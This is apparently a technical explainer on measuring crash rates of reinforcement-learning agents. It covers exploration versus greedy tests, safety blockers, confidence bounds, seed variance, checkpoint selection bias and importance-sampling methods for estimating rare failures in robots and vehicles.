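*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that learning curves from greedy tests and from training can look much the same, so readers have to check which kind a paper shows.

Sometimes an agent learns on the same machine it is meant to control, so nobody ever uses the greedy policy on its own. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that greedy tests then don't reflect the losses incurred during learning.

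*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that ε-greedy policies tend to score higher than greedy ones on Atari games, and that researchers often leave some exploration on when they test. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "evaluated after training" whether the policy was greedy.

### Walking along a cliff

The standard example of the difference comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. In a grid 12 squares wide and four high, an agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between the corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It can move in four directions and explores with ε = 0.1.

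Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with SARSA, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the Q-value of the agent's actual next action:

$$ y_{\text{SARSA}}=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

The next action $a'_{\text{taken}}$ is sometimes random.

The Q-learning target assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next step onwards. A greedy agent can walk along the edge safely, so Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge and takes 13 steps. But the agent is still exploring, so each exposed step carries the same 2.5% risk as the robot's visits to the dock edge. The route has 11 exposed steps, one at the start and ten along the edge. Ignoring detours, the chance of falling is

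$$1-0.975^{11}\approx 0.24$$

The greedy version of the same policy never falls.

SARSA's values include the effect of the random actions. A 2.5% risk of losing 100 points is an expected loss of 2.5 points per step, or more than 27 points over the 11 exposed steps. A route along the top row takes only four extra steps. SARSA therefore learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, where a single random step usually does no harm.

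| | Q-learning, along the edge | SARSA, along the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without exploration | 13 | 17 |
| Chance of falling with ε = 0.1 | 24% | About 2.5% |
| Falls in 500 trips with ε = 0.1, including repeat falls | About 160 | About 13 |
| Chance of falling without exploration | 0 | 0 |

SARSA is much safer in training. If the designer switches off exploration at deployment, the two policies are equally safe and Q-learning's is quicker, so a designer who trains in a simulator may well prefer Q-learning. If the agent keeps exploring after deployment, SARSA remains the safer choice. According to the textbook, both methods would learn the path along the edge if ε shrank gradually to zero.

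A greedy test removes the agent's own random actions but no other disturbances. Suppose the real floor is slippery, and a tenth of all steps go in a random direction whatever the agent chooses. The route along the edge then has a 24% crash rate again, even with exploration off, although its crash rate in a test on a dry floor would have been zero. Q-learning could have learned to avoid the edge by training on the slippery floor, because the slips would have been part of the environment.

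### Removing noise from a robot's commands

Robots with continuous actions often explore by adding noise to each command. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit how much a policy's expected cost can change when the designer removes the noise:

$$\big|J_c(\text{with noise})-J_c(\text{without noise})\big|\le L\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

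In this formula, σ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of variables in each command, and $L$ measures how sharply the cost responds to changes in the commands. With four motors, σ = 0.01 and $L$ = 0.5, the cost can change by 0.01, which is the entire budget if the limit is 0.01 falls per episode. $L$ can also grow with the length of the episode. The proof assumes that the cost changes smoothly, which is doubtful at the edge of a cliff.

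In one test, a simple control problem, removing the noise lowered the cost enough that the policies consistently stayed within a limit. In a small grid world, removing it made almost no difference. With a simulated swimmer and a simulated hopper, the cost was energy use, and the gap in cost with and without noise widened as the training noise increased. These last two tests show that noise matters, but they don't measure how much it affects crashes.

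The formula limits the size of the change but doesn't give its direction. Removing randomness can also make an agent more dangerous, as it did in Pong.

### An agent that keeps learning

The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* kept attempting catastrophes long after it had mastered the game. To find out whether random actions or forgetting caused this, Saunders and colleagues compared the agent's normal policy, which samples each action from its network's probabilities, with always taking the most probable action. They tested both with learning on and with the network frozen. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

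| | Still learning | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Greedy | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

While it was still learning, the greedy agent made an attempt about once every 13 episodes, almost seven times as often as the agent that chose randomly. It should have made fewer attempts if random actions were the main cause. The rate fell only when learning stopped, so Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting was the problem. Random actions played a small part, since the agent that chose randomly still made an attempt about once every 330 episodes after learning stopped.

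They don't explain why the greedy agent did worse while learning. Forgetting may sometimes have made the catastrophic action the most probable one. A greedy agent would then take it every time, while a random one would often pick something else.

A frozen greedy test of this agent would have given a crash rate of zero. If the agent had kept learning while choosing actions greedily, it would have made about 79 attempts in 1,000 episodes. During training, the ordinary agent's probability of a catastrophic action kept swinging between about one in a billion and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game.

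Even frequent tests can miss the periods when an agent is dangerous. Suppose an agent is in a dangerous phase for 1% of its training, and researchers freeze and test it at 20 random moments. The chance that they miss every dangerous phase is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. If an agent will keep learning after deployment, its designer needs to count failures while it learns, with the same exploration and updates it will use once deployed.

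### Whether the policy or the blocker is safe

The Pong figures count attempted catastrophes because a blocker prevented actual ones throughout the tests. Counting only actual catastrophes would have given zero in all four tests and hidden the effect of learning.

A good enough blocker prevents every safety violation, whatever the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent stays safe throughout training if its blocker is valid, and reports no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. There were none even at the start of training, when the policy had learned nothing, so the absence of violations is evidence only about the blocker.

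*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested policies with and without a blocker. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Before each command, the blocker used a model of the drone to check that the command would leave it a safe path. If it wouldn't, the blocker changed the command as little as possible. Some policies were trained with the blocker on and penalized for each correction. The table shows the policies' average scores, out of a maximum of 250.

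| Training | Score with blocker | Score without blocker |
|---|---|---|
| No blocker, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Blocker, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Blocker, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Blocker, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Blocker, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

None of the policies broke a limit in the tests with the blocker on, but all of them did with it off. Those trained with larger penalties broke limits less often, while those trained with small penalties depended on the blocker so heavily that they could hardly fly without it. At a weight of 10, the average score was the same with or without the blocker, so the score alone would not have shown that the policy was unsafe without it.

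The designer may plan to keep the blocker permanently, in which case the crash rate that matters is the rate for the policy and blocker together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, uses the same blocker in training and at deployment, and its policies learn to avoid actions that would trigger a correction. The combined crash rate is no longer valid if someone later replaces the blocker or copies the policy to a robot without one.

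Switching off exploration can also accidentally switch off a blocker. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, add hand-written safety rules to ε-greedy agents. In one version the rules check only random actions, and in the other they check every action. The first version has no blocker in a greedy test, because the agent takes no random actions. Nikonova and colleagues warn that this version may behave unsafely once exploration ends, for example in a state it has never seen. Both versions had fewer deaths during training than an ordinary agent in all five games they tried, but those counts don't cover what happened afterwards.

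### When every available action is safe

Another way to make the policy's choices harmless is to give it only safe options. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, do this for a simulated four-rotor drone that has to fly to a point and hover there. The agent doesn't control the rotors directly. It chooses from a list of controllers, each of which is supposed to keep the drone within a safe set of states $X$. If $F(x,a)$ is the state that follows when controller $a$ acts in state $x$, the requirement is

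$$F(x,a)\in X\quad\text{for every } x\in X \text{ and every available } a$$

A set with this property is *forward invariant*. A drone that starts inside it stays inside, whatever order the agent uses the controllers in.

Tsai and colleagues trained an agent with deep Q-learning, then tested four ways of choosing controllers, each on 40 ten-second flights.

| Choice of controller | Unsafe flights | Average reward | Average number of switches | Largest pitch angle |
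|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| 10% random | 0 | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| 30% random | 0 | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| Fully random | 0 | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

Training improved the reward and made the drone switch controllers far less often, but it had almost no effect on safety. The greedy policy's crash rate of zero can't be credited to learning, because choosing controllers at random did just as well. On the cliff, by contrast, a fully random agent would fall almost every time.

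The proof is weaker than the requirement because it finds a separate safe region for each controller. Switching quickly between controllers that are each stable can still make a machine unstable, unless a single safe region works for all of them. The fully random flights are useful evidence because they switched controllers at nearly every one of their 1,000 time steps and stayed safe. But forty flights could easily miss a rare failure.

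The same comparison would be useful in other tests with a blocker or a restricted set of actions. If a random policy also has no crashes, the result shows that the safeguards work but gives little evidence of what the agent has learned. The random policy is best run in a simulator, in case the safeguards don't work.

### What to report with a crash rate

A reader needs to know at least five things about the test:

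- **Exploration.** The report should say whether exploration was on and how much there was, such as the value of ε or the size of the noise.
- **Learning.** It should say whether the network was frozen, and which version the researchers tested. As *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes, the original tests of deep Q-networks used the best policy found in training, which need not be the last.
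- **Blocker.** It should say whether a blocker was on and how often it stepped in. Where failures do no harm, results with and without it are more informative than either alone.
- **Starting conditions.** Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues began their simulated tests from 100 states that the blocker had certified as safe. This is reasonable for comparing policies, but a real drone may start in worse positions. If 1% of real flights began in a state from which no policy could recover, the true crash rate would be at least 1%, even if the test found none.
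- **Definition of a crash.** A report should say whether it counts falls (0.32 per trip for Q-learning on the cliff) or episodes with a fall (24% of trips), and whether attempts that a blocker stopped are included. It should also say how serious an event has to be. The drone's violations included flying slightly too far or too fast, which is much less serious than hitting the ground.

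## How many test episodes a low crash rate requires

The greedy drone policy that had no unsafe flights in 40 could still have a crash rate of about 7%. If a frozen policy has a true crash rate $p$ and the test episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no crashes in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean test is

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

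The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The formula gives a 95% upper bound, so if testers calculate it for many policies, it will be too low for at most 5% of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same formula for failures in robot trials.

| Episodes, all without a crash | 95% upper bound on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
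| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

At ten seconds each, three million drone flights would take almost a year of non-stop flying.

One crash in 100 episodes raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. With $k$ crashes, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it in *CORE-RL* to test policies from suppliers who won't reveal how the policies work. They warn against the more familiar margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed crash rate. That margin is zero after a test with no crashes, even if the test had only five episodes.

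Both bounds require independent episodes, so GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a new random state and redraw all the noise for each episode. Independence is harder to achieve with real robots because, as *Physical AI* points out, trials may share a set-up, an operator or one continuous run. For example, a hundred warehouse trips on the same dry morning provide very little evidence about how a robot performs on wet floors.

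### The cost of comparing two methods

Finding out which of two policies is safer takes many more episodes than bounding the crash rate of one. For true crash rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of episodes each policy needs is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

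| Crash rates | Episodes per policy | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

Detecting that one policy crashes twice as often as another takes about 70 crashes in total across both policies' tests, however rare crashes are. Larger differences take much less testing to detect. For example, about 100 episodes per policy are enough to distinguish a crash rate of 1% from one of 10%.

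Testing both policies under the same conditions can also reduce the number of episodes needed. If the first policy crashes in 1% of episodes, and the second crashes in those same episodes and another 1%, about 800 matched pairs are enough to tell their crash rates apart. Matching doesn't reduce the number if the two policies crash in unrelated situations.

### Why one trained agent is not enough

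These calculations compare two finished policies, but researchers usually want to compare the methods that produced them. A number called the *training seed* fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights. The same method can produce a safe agent with one seed and a dangerous one with another.

Suppose nine out of ten training runs produce an agent that crashes in 0.1% of episodes, and the tenth produces one that crashes in 20%. The method's average crash rate is about 2.1%, but a researcher who trains one agent and tests it for a million episodes will measure either 0.1% or 20% very precisely.

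With $S$ separately trained agents and $m$ test episodes for each, the variance of the average crash rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{S\,m}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance of the agents' true crash rates and $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$ is the average variance from one episode to the next. More episodes reduce only the second term. In the example, ten agents with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. With 10,000 episodes each, it is still 1.9. Forty agents with 100 episodes each reduce it to 1.0, with 4,000 episodes in total instead of 100,000.

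The 3/n argument also applies to training runs, although a small number of runs requires the exact formula. If ten agents all turn out safe, up to 26% of the method's training runs could still produce an unsafe agent. With three agents, the figure is 63%.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of eight methods and tested every agent on 1,000 episodes. In a lane-keeping task, the agents trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) stayed safe in 64.2% of their 10,000 episodes. If all those episodes were independent tests of one policy, the 95% interval would run from 63.3% to 65.1%. Yun and colleagues calculate their interval from the differences between agents, using an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the agents, and it runs from 32.5% to 99.6%. The agents trained with model predictive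 shielding had such similar safety rates that their interval was only 97.5% to 98.2%.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separately measured the variation due to luck in the test episodes and the variation due to real differences between agents. The study trained 30 agents of each of two types to fetch a ball in a small grid world, then tested each finished agent three more times. Luck explained 25% of the variation in the gap between the two types, and differences between agents explained most of the rest. Detecting a five-point gap in success rates would take 43 pairs of agents with one test each, or 36 pairs with three tests each.

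The opposite was true of a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. Luck in testing explained 76% of the variation in that verdict, and retesting changed it for eight of the 30 agents that had a memory. A label such as "safe" could be just as unstable. An agent with a 1% crash rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash, so it could easily pass one test and fail the next.

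A few seeds can also give a false impression of agreement. In *CRAX*, the half-width of the 95% interval for final rewards and costs fell, on average, from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that the bootstrap, a common way to calculate such intervals, can't be trusted with fewer than about 100 seeds.

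### Reporting both kinds of variation

Suppose two methods each produce ten agents, and every agent is tested on 100 episodes.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes for each agent | 1, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 0 for nine agents, 20 for the other |
| Average crash rate | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation between agents | 1.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Standard deviation expected from test luck alone | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
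| Estimated real variation between agents | 0 | 6.2 points |
| Highest crash rate of any agent, with 95% upper bound | 4% (9%) | 20% (28%) |

The estimate of real variation comes from subtracting one variance from another:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=s^2-\frac{1}{m}\,\overline{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between agents, $\hat p_i$ is the observed crash rate of agent $i$, and the bar means an average over agents. If the result is negative, the estimate is zero. Method A's agents differ no more than equally safe agents would by chance. Method B usually works but sometimes fails badly, which the 2% average hides.

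The simplest good practice is to publish the number of crashes and episodes for every agent, because readers can calculate everything else from those. A report that gives only summaries needs an interval for each agent, based on its episodes, and an interval for the method, based on the differences between agents. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, makes this distinction and lists the success rate for each training seed separately. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* adds that an interval for the method's average is a poor guide to how much individual agents vary. Someone who will deploy a single agent may care more about a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains a given share of agents.

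### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

Researchers usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and test each one. If they then report the crash rate of the checkpoint that crashed least in those tests, it tends to be lower than that checkpoint's true crash rate.

Suppose a run has 50 checkpoints, all with a true crash rate of 3%, and each gets its own 100 test episodes. The chance that a particular checkpoint has no crashes is $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%. The chance that at least one of the 50 has none is

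$$1-(1-0.048)^{50}\approx 0.91$$

The researchers will therefore probably find a checkpoint with no crashes in its test episodes, though it is no safer than the other 49. It would crash three times on average in another 100 episodes.

Recent papers report signs of the same bias in performance scores. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests each checkpoint on 100 episodes. The best of about 20 checkpoints scored 5.5 to 13.6 points higher than the average of the last five, depending on the method. Some of that gap is real, because some policies got worse late in training. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which searches for new learning algorithms, retested its winners, and their scores fell on seven of nine tasks.

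### The SafeDQN driving study

In *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues selected checkpoints partly by crash rate. Their algorithm, SafeDQN, learns separate estimates of reward and crash risk and combines them to choose each action. They trained it four times on each of six simulated traffic scenarios and regularly tested the policy on 100 episodes.

Policies of this kind often get worse late in training, so Schmidt and colleagues selected a checkpoint from each run instead of reporting the last one. They discarded every checkpoint with a crash rate above the run's 10th percentile, took the one with the highest return from the rest, and averaged the results over the runs. They do not describe retesting the chosen checkpoints. The number of checkpoints is unclear, because they give a testing interval of 50 million steps but a training length of 2 million.

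SafeDQN's crash rate is listed as 0 ± 0 in five of the six scenarios and 18 ± 8% in the other. Four crash-free tests of 100 episodes each would normally give an upper bound of 0.75% on the average crash rate of the four policies. But if every checkpoint really had a crash rate of 1.5%, about 22% of the tests would still be crash-free. The 10th percentile of the measured crash rates would therefore usually be zero, and only checkpoints with no recorded crashes would remain. The table would show 0 for a policy that crashes about once in 67 episodes.

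The "± 0" means only that the selected checkpoints all had the same score, so it doesn't make the result more certain either. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), for example, a robot arm succeeded in two of 32 trials in each of two sessions, which gives a success rate of 6.25% ± 0%, but 64 trials can't establish that the true rate is exactly 6.25%.

SafeDQN may still be safer than the other algorithms. Schmidt and colleagues selected checkpoints for all of them in the same way, and PPO still had crash rates of 2% to 20%. They also plotted total crashes over all the tests, which avoids the selection problem, and concluded that SafeDQN was much safer in five scenarios. But ordinary DQN also had a crash rate of 0 in three of those five, so the selected crash rates don't show which of the two was safer there.

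### Testing again after the choice

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint using one set of episodes and measure its crash rate on new ones. If SafeDQN's selected policies had a crash rate of 1.5%, each would crash about 15 times in a new test of 1,000 episodes. Yun and colleagues follow this procedure, using ten-episode tests to choose one checkpoint from each run and then testing it on 1,000 new episodes.

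In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak, Jordan and colleagues apply the same principle to recorded data. They use one part of the data to search for a better policy and another to test whether it is safe, and keep the existing policy if the new one fails.

Fresh test episodes can serve as a fresh test only once. If the chosen checkpoint crashes and the researchers try the next one on the same episodes, they are using those episodes to select a checkpoint. To guard against this, Reveron-Fonseca sealed 64 new maps until the analysis plan was fixed, and used software that blocked reopening them with a different plan.

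Researchers who can't run a fresh test can use a stricter bound. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) considers testing several policies separately and choosing the one with the lowest bound. If each of 50 bounds has 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the lowest is only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. To restore it to 95%, each bound needs 99.9% confidence, and 100 episodes without a crash then show only that the crash rate is below 6.7%. Another 100 crash-free episodes with the chosen policy would bring the bound back to 3%.

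### Seeds and episodes in recent papers

*Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 seeds as standard practice in reinforcement learning generally. Most of the recent safe-learning papers listed here use that many or fewer, though these few papers aren't a representative sample. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses 3 to 10 seeds, depending on the task. The last two columns of the table show what we could conclude from each design if no agent crashed in its tests.

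| Study | Agents per method | Test episodes per agent | Upper bound on one agent's crash rate | Upper bound on the share of runs that produce an unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | 4 | 100 | 3.0% | 53% |
| *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, robot tasks | 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 63% |
| *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, hardest driving task | 10 | 50 | 5.8% | 26% |
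| *CRAX* | 10 | 128 | 2.3% | 26% |
| Yun and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the tests would expose every unsafe agent. The driving tests in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* also reuse the same 50 episode seeds for every agent and use scenarios from training, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would drive on unfamiliar roads.

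Tests on physical robots are usually even smaller. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials per task on hardware and 200 in simulation for each policy and condition. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". At 95% confidence, 50 trials without a crash still allow a crash rate as high as 5.8%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a crash, unless a faster estimation method could replace most of them.

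## Finding and estimating rare crashes with fewer tests

A tester who wants to find a single crash and see what went wrong with a policy can go straight to the most dangerous-looking conditions and stop at the first failure. Estimating how often crashes happen is harder. The tests have to cover every kind of crash, because a tester can't work out the overall rate from a hundred crashes on the same patch of oil. The tester also has to know how much more common each condition was in the tests than in reality.

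Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, present a method for finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur. It assumes that the tester can choose the conditions at the start of an episode, such as a robot's pose or the shape of a road, but can't control chance events afterwards. A network called a failure predictor estimates $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails from starting conditions $x$. A prediction takes almost no time compared with running an episode, so the tester can use the predictor to screen thousands of starting conditions before each test.

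### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The predictor needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. One agent that Uesato and colleagues tested, a simulated humanoid, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after being trained for fewer than 300,000. Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often, so the researchers train the predictor on the existing training records, which takes no new episodes. For each episode, the records include the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, the amount of exploration noise, and whether the agent failed. The researchers leave out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very frequently.

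A simplified model shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ measures how dangerous the starting conditions are and $h$ measures how weak version θ of the agent is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn $g$. The predictor may still be badly wrong about $h$ for the final agent, but that does no harm. Doubling every prediction changes neither the order of the conditions nor the proportions in which the tester samples them.

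To search for a failure, the method draws a batch of starting conditions from the real distribution (1,000 for a driving agent and 10,000 for the humanoid) and tests the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent survives, the method draws a new batch. New batches add some variety, which helps because a real predictor may be wrong about the condition it ranks as most dangerous. With a perfect predictor, it would be best to test the single most dangerous condition repeatedly.

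### Why the ideal weight is a square root

To estimate the crash rate, the method draws conditions from a new distribution

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[\sqrt{f(x)}\big]$$

where $p$ is the real distribution. In practice it draws $x$ from $p$, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again. After $T$ tests, the estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}$$

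where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. The tester can calculate $Z$ by running the predictor on many conditions without testing the agent on any of them. Because this is importance sampling, the estimate is correct on average even with an inaccurate predictor, as long as $f$ is never zero where the agent can fail.

It might seem better to sample conditions in direct proportion to their danger. But if the tester samples in proportion to $p(x)g(x)$, for any positive function $g$, and the true crash rate is $P$, the variance of a single test is

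$$\mathbb{E}_p[g]\;\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{f}{g}\right]-P^2$$

Random testing means $g=1$, which makes the first term $1\times P$. Sampling in proportion to danger means $g=f$, which makes it $P\times 1$. As long as every starting condition carries some risk, the two methods have the same variance. The variance is lowest at their geometric mean, $g=\sqrt f$.

Suppose 0.1% of the warehouse robot's trips start with a lopsided load and have a 1% chance of a crash, while every other trip has a one-in-a-million chance.

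| Sampling | Share of tests with a lopsided load | Tests needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1% | 9.1 million |
| Square root of danger | 9% | 1.0 million |
| In proportion to danger | 91% | 9.1 million |

Random testing wastes nearly all its tests on ordinary trips. Sampling in proportion to danger includes so few ordinary trips that each crash among them gets a weight of 11 and skews the estimate. Taking the square root of $f$ makes a difference only because chance still affects the outcome after a trip starts. If the starting conditions fully determined the outcome, $f$ would always be 0 or 1 and so equal its square root, and the tester should sample only conditions that lead to a crash.

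### Results on two simulated agents

Uesato and colleagues tested a car, which failed if it hit a wall on a randomly generated track, and a humanoid, which had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimates had to come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
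| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

On the humanoid, random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the predictor took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train. Random testing would also have needed more episodes than all of training to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

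The predictor reduced the number of tests needed to find a fall about 3,100-fold, but the number needed to estimate the fall rate only 34-fold. The second reduction was smaller because estimating the rate requires sampling all of the agent's weaknesses, while finding a fall requires only one.

A simpler search replays the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, but for one of the five agents, none of these conditions caused a fall. An agent can learn to handle the poses it has fallen from and still fall from others.

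The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the tests gave no way to rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a policy that was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose by random testing. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last policy would have been a poor choice.

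### When a strong agent fails in new ways

The method depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. This is plausible for a humanoid that starts off balance, since an awkward pose is hard for any version. It is less plausible when a more skilled agent encounters new dangers. For example, an early warehouse robot that falls near the start of every trip never reaches the place where forklifts cross, so its failures don't help predict a later version's collisions there.

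Suppose another 0.1% of trips meet a forklift, also with a 1% chance of a crash, but the predictor puts this chance at one in 100 million because the weak robots never got that far. The true crash rate is now 2.1 in 100,000. In an evaluation of 10,000 tests, the method would run about one forklift trip, so only about one evaluation in 110 would include a forklift crash. That crash's large weight would push the estimate to more than 50 times the true rate. The estimates are still correct on average, but a single evaluation would usually give about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate.

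If the predictor gave forklift trips a risk of exactly zero, no number of tests would reveal the error. A common safeguard is to mix in other cases so that every condition has some chance of being tested, as He and colleagues do in their robot tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, mixes in samples from the natural distribution to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the tests came from the natural distribution, no weight could exceed 10. But 10,000 tests would still have less than a 2% chance of including a forklift crash, so the safeguard limits the overestimates but is unlikely to find the missing failure.

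Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against five million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. The check is good evidence that the predictor didn't miss most of the failures in either task, but it can't rule out that the predictor missed a smaller share, because an estimate that left out half of all failures would still be within a factor of three of the true rate. They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents.

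They also see some reason for optimism, because a predictor trained on weak agents usually overestimates risk, and the humanoid's predictor assigns higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. They suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for random testing to find.

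### Falling left and falling right

An estimate can also miss a failure type when the danger builds up over many steps. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a controller that balances a pendulum while random pushes disturb it. No single push determines the outcome, so a predictor that looks only at the starting conditions would help little.

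One way to find failures in such a system is *adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues described in 2020. A second reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances and earns a reward for causing a failure, with a preference for likely disturbances. In a test of a self-driving car, this agent might control a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a second method, based on a diffusion model, to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures where random testing found none.

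Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure and may find only that one. Corso and colleagues instead train a disturbance policy to imitate the whole range of disturbances that lead to failure. The policy first learns from the runs that came closest to failing, then from progressively closer ones until only real failures count. Importance weights then correct for the policy producing these disturbances more often than they would naturally occur.

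The pendulum can fall left or right. With continuous pushes it fell about twice in 100,000 runs, and each estimate used 50,000 runs. With one disturbance policy, the estimates were 51% too low on average, because the policy tended to find falls in only one direction. Ten repeats differed by only about two percentage points, so a tester who judged accuracy by their agreement would have trusted the wrong answer. With two policies, one specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right, and the average estimate was only 4% too low.

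A tester usually doesn't know how many types of failure there are. Four policies did almost as well as two here, so a few extra policies may do little harm. However, the method failed in early experiments with many disturbance variables, and a real robot would have many.

The pendulum runs also lasted only 20 steps. Over long runs, the weights multiply and can become extremely uneven. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, avoid this for a network of two queues by weighting each state separately:

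$$w(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{\tilde\pi(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the share of time the real network spends in state $x$, and $\tilde\pi(x)$ is the same share for a busier version that overflows more often. These shares are usually unknown, so a neural network estimates their ratio from simulated steps. Its estimates had lower errors than those of the standard method, which weights whole paths. This approach suits a system that runs indefinitely and is sometimes overloaded, but it is less obviously suited to a robot whose episode ends with a fall.

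### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

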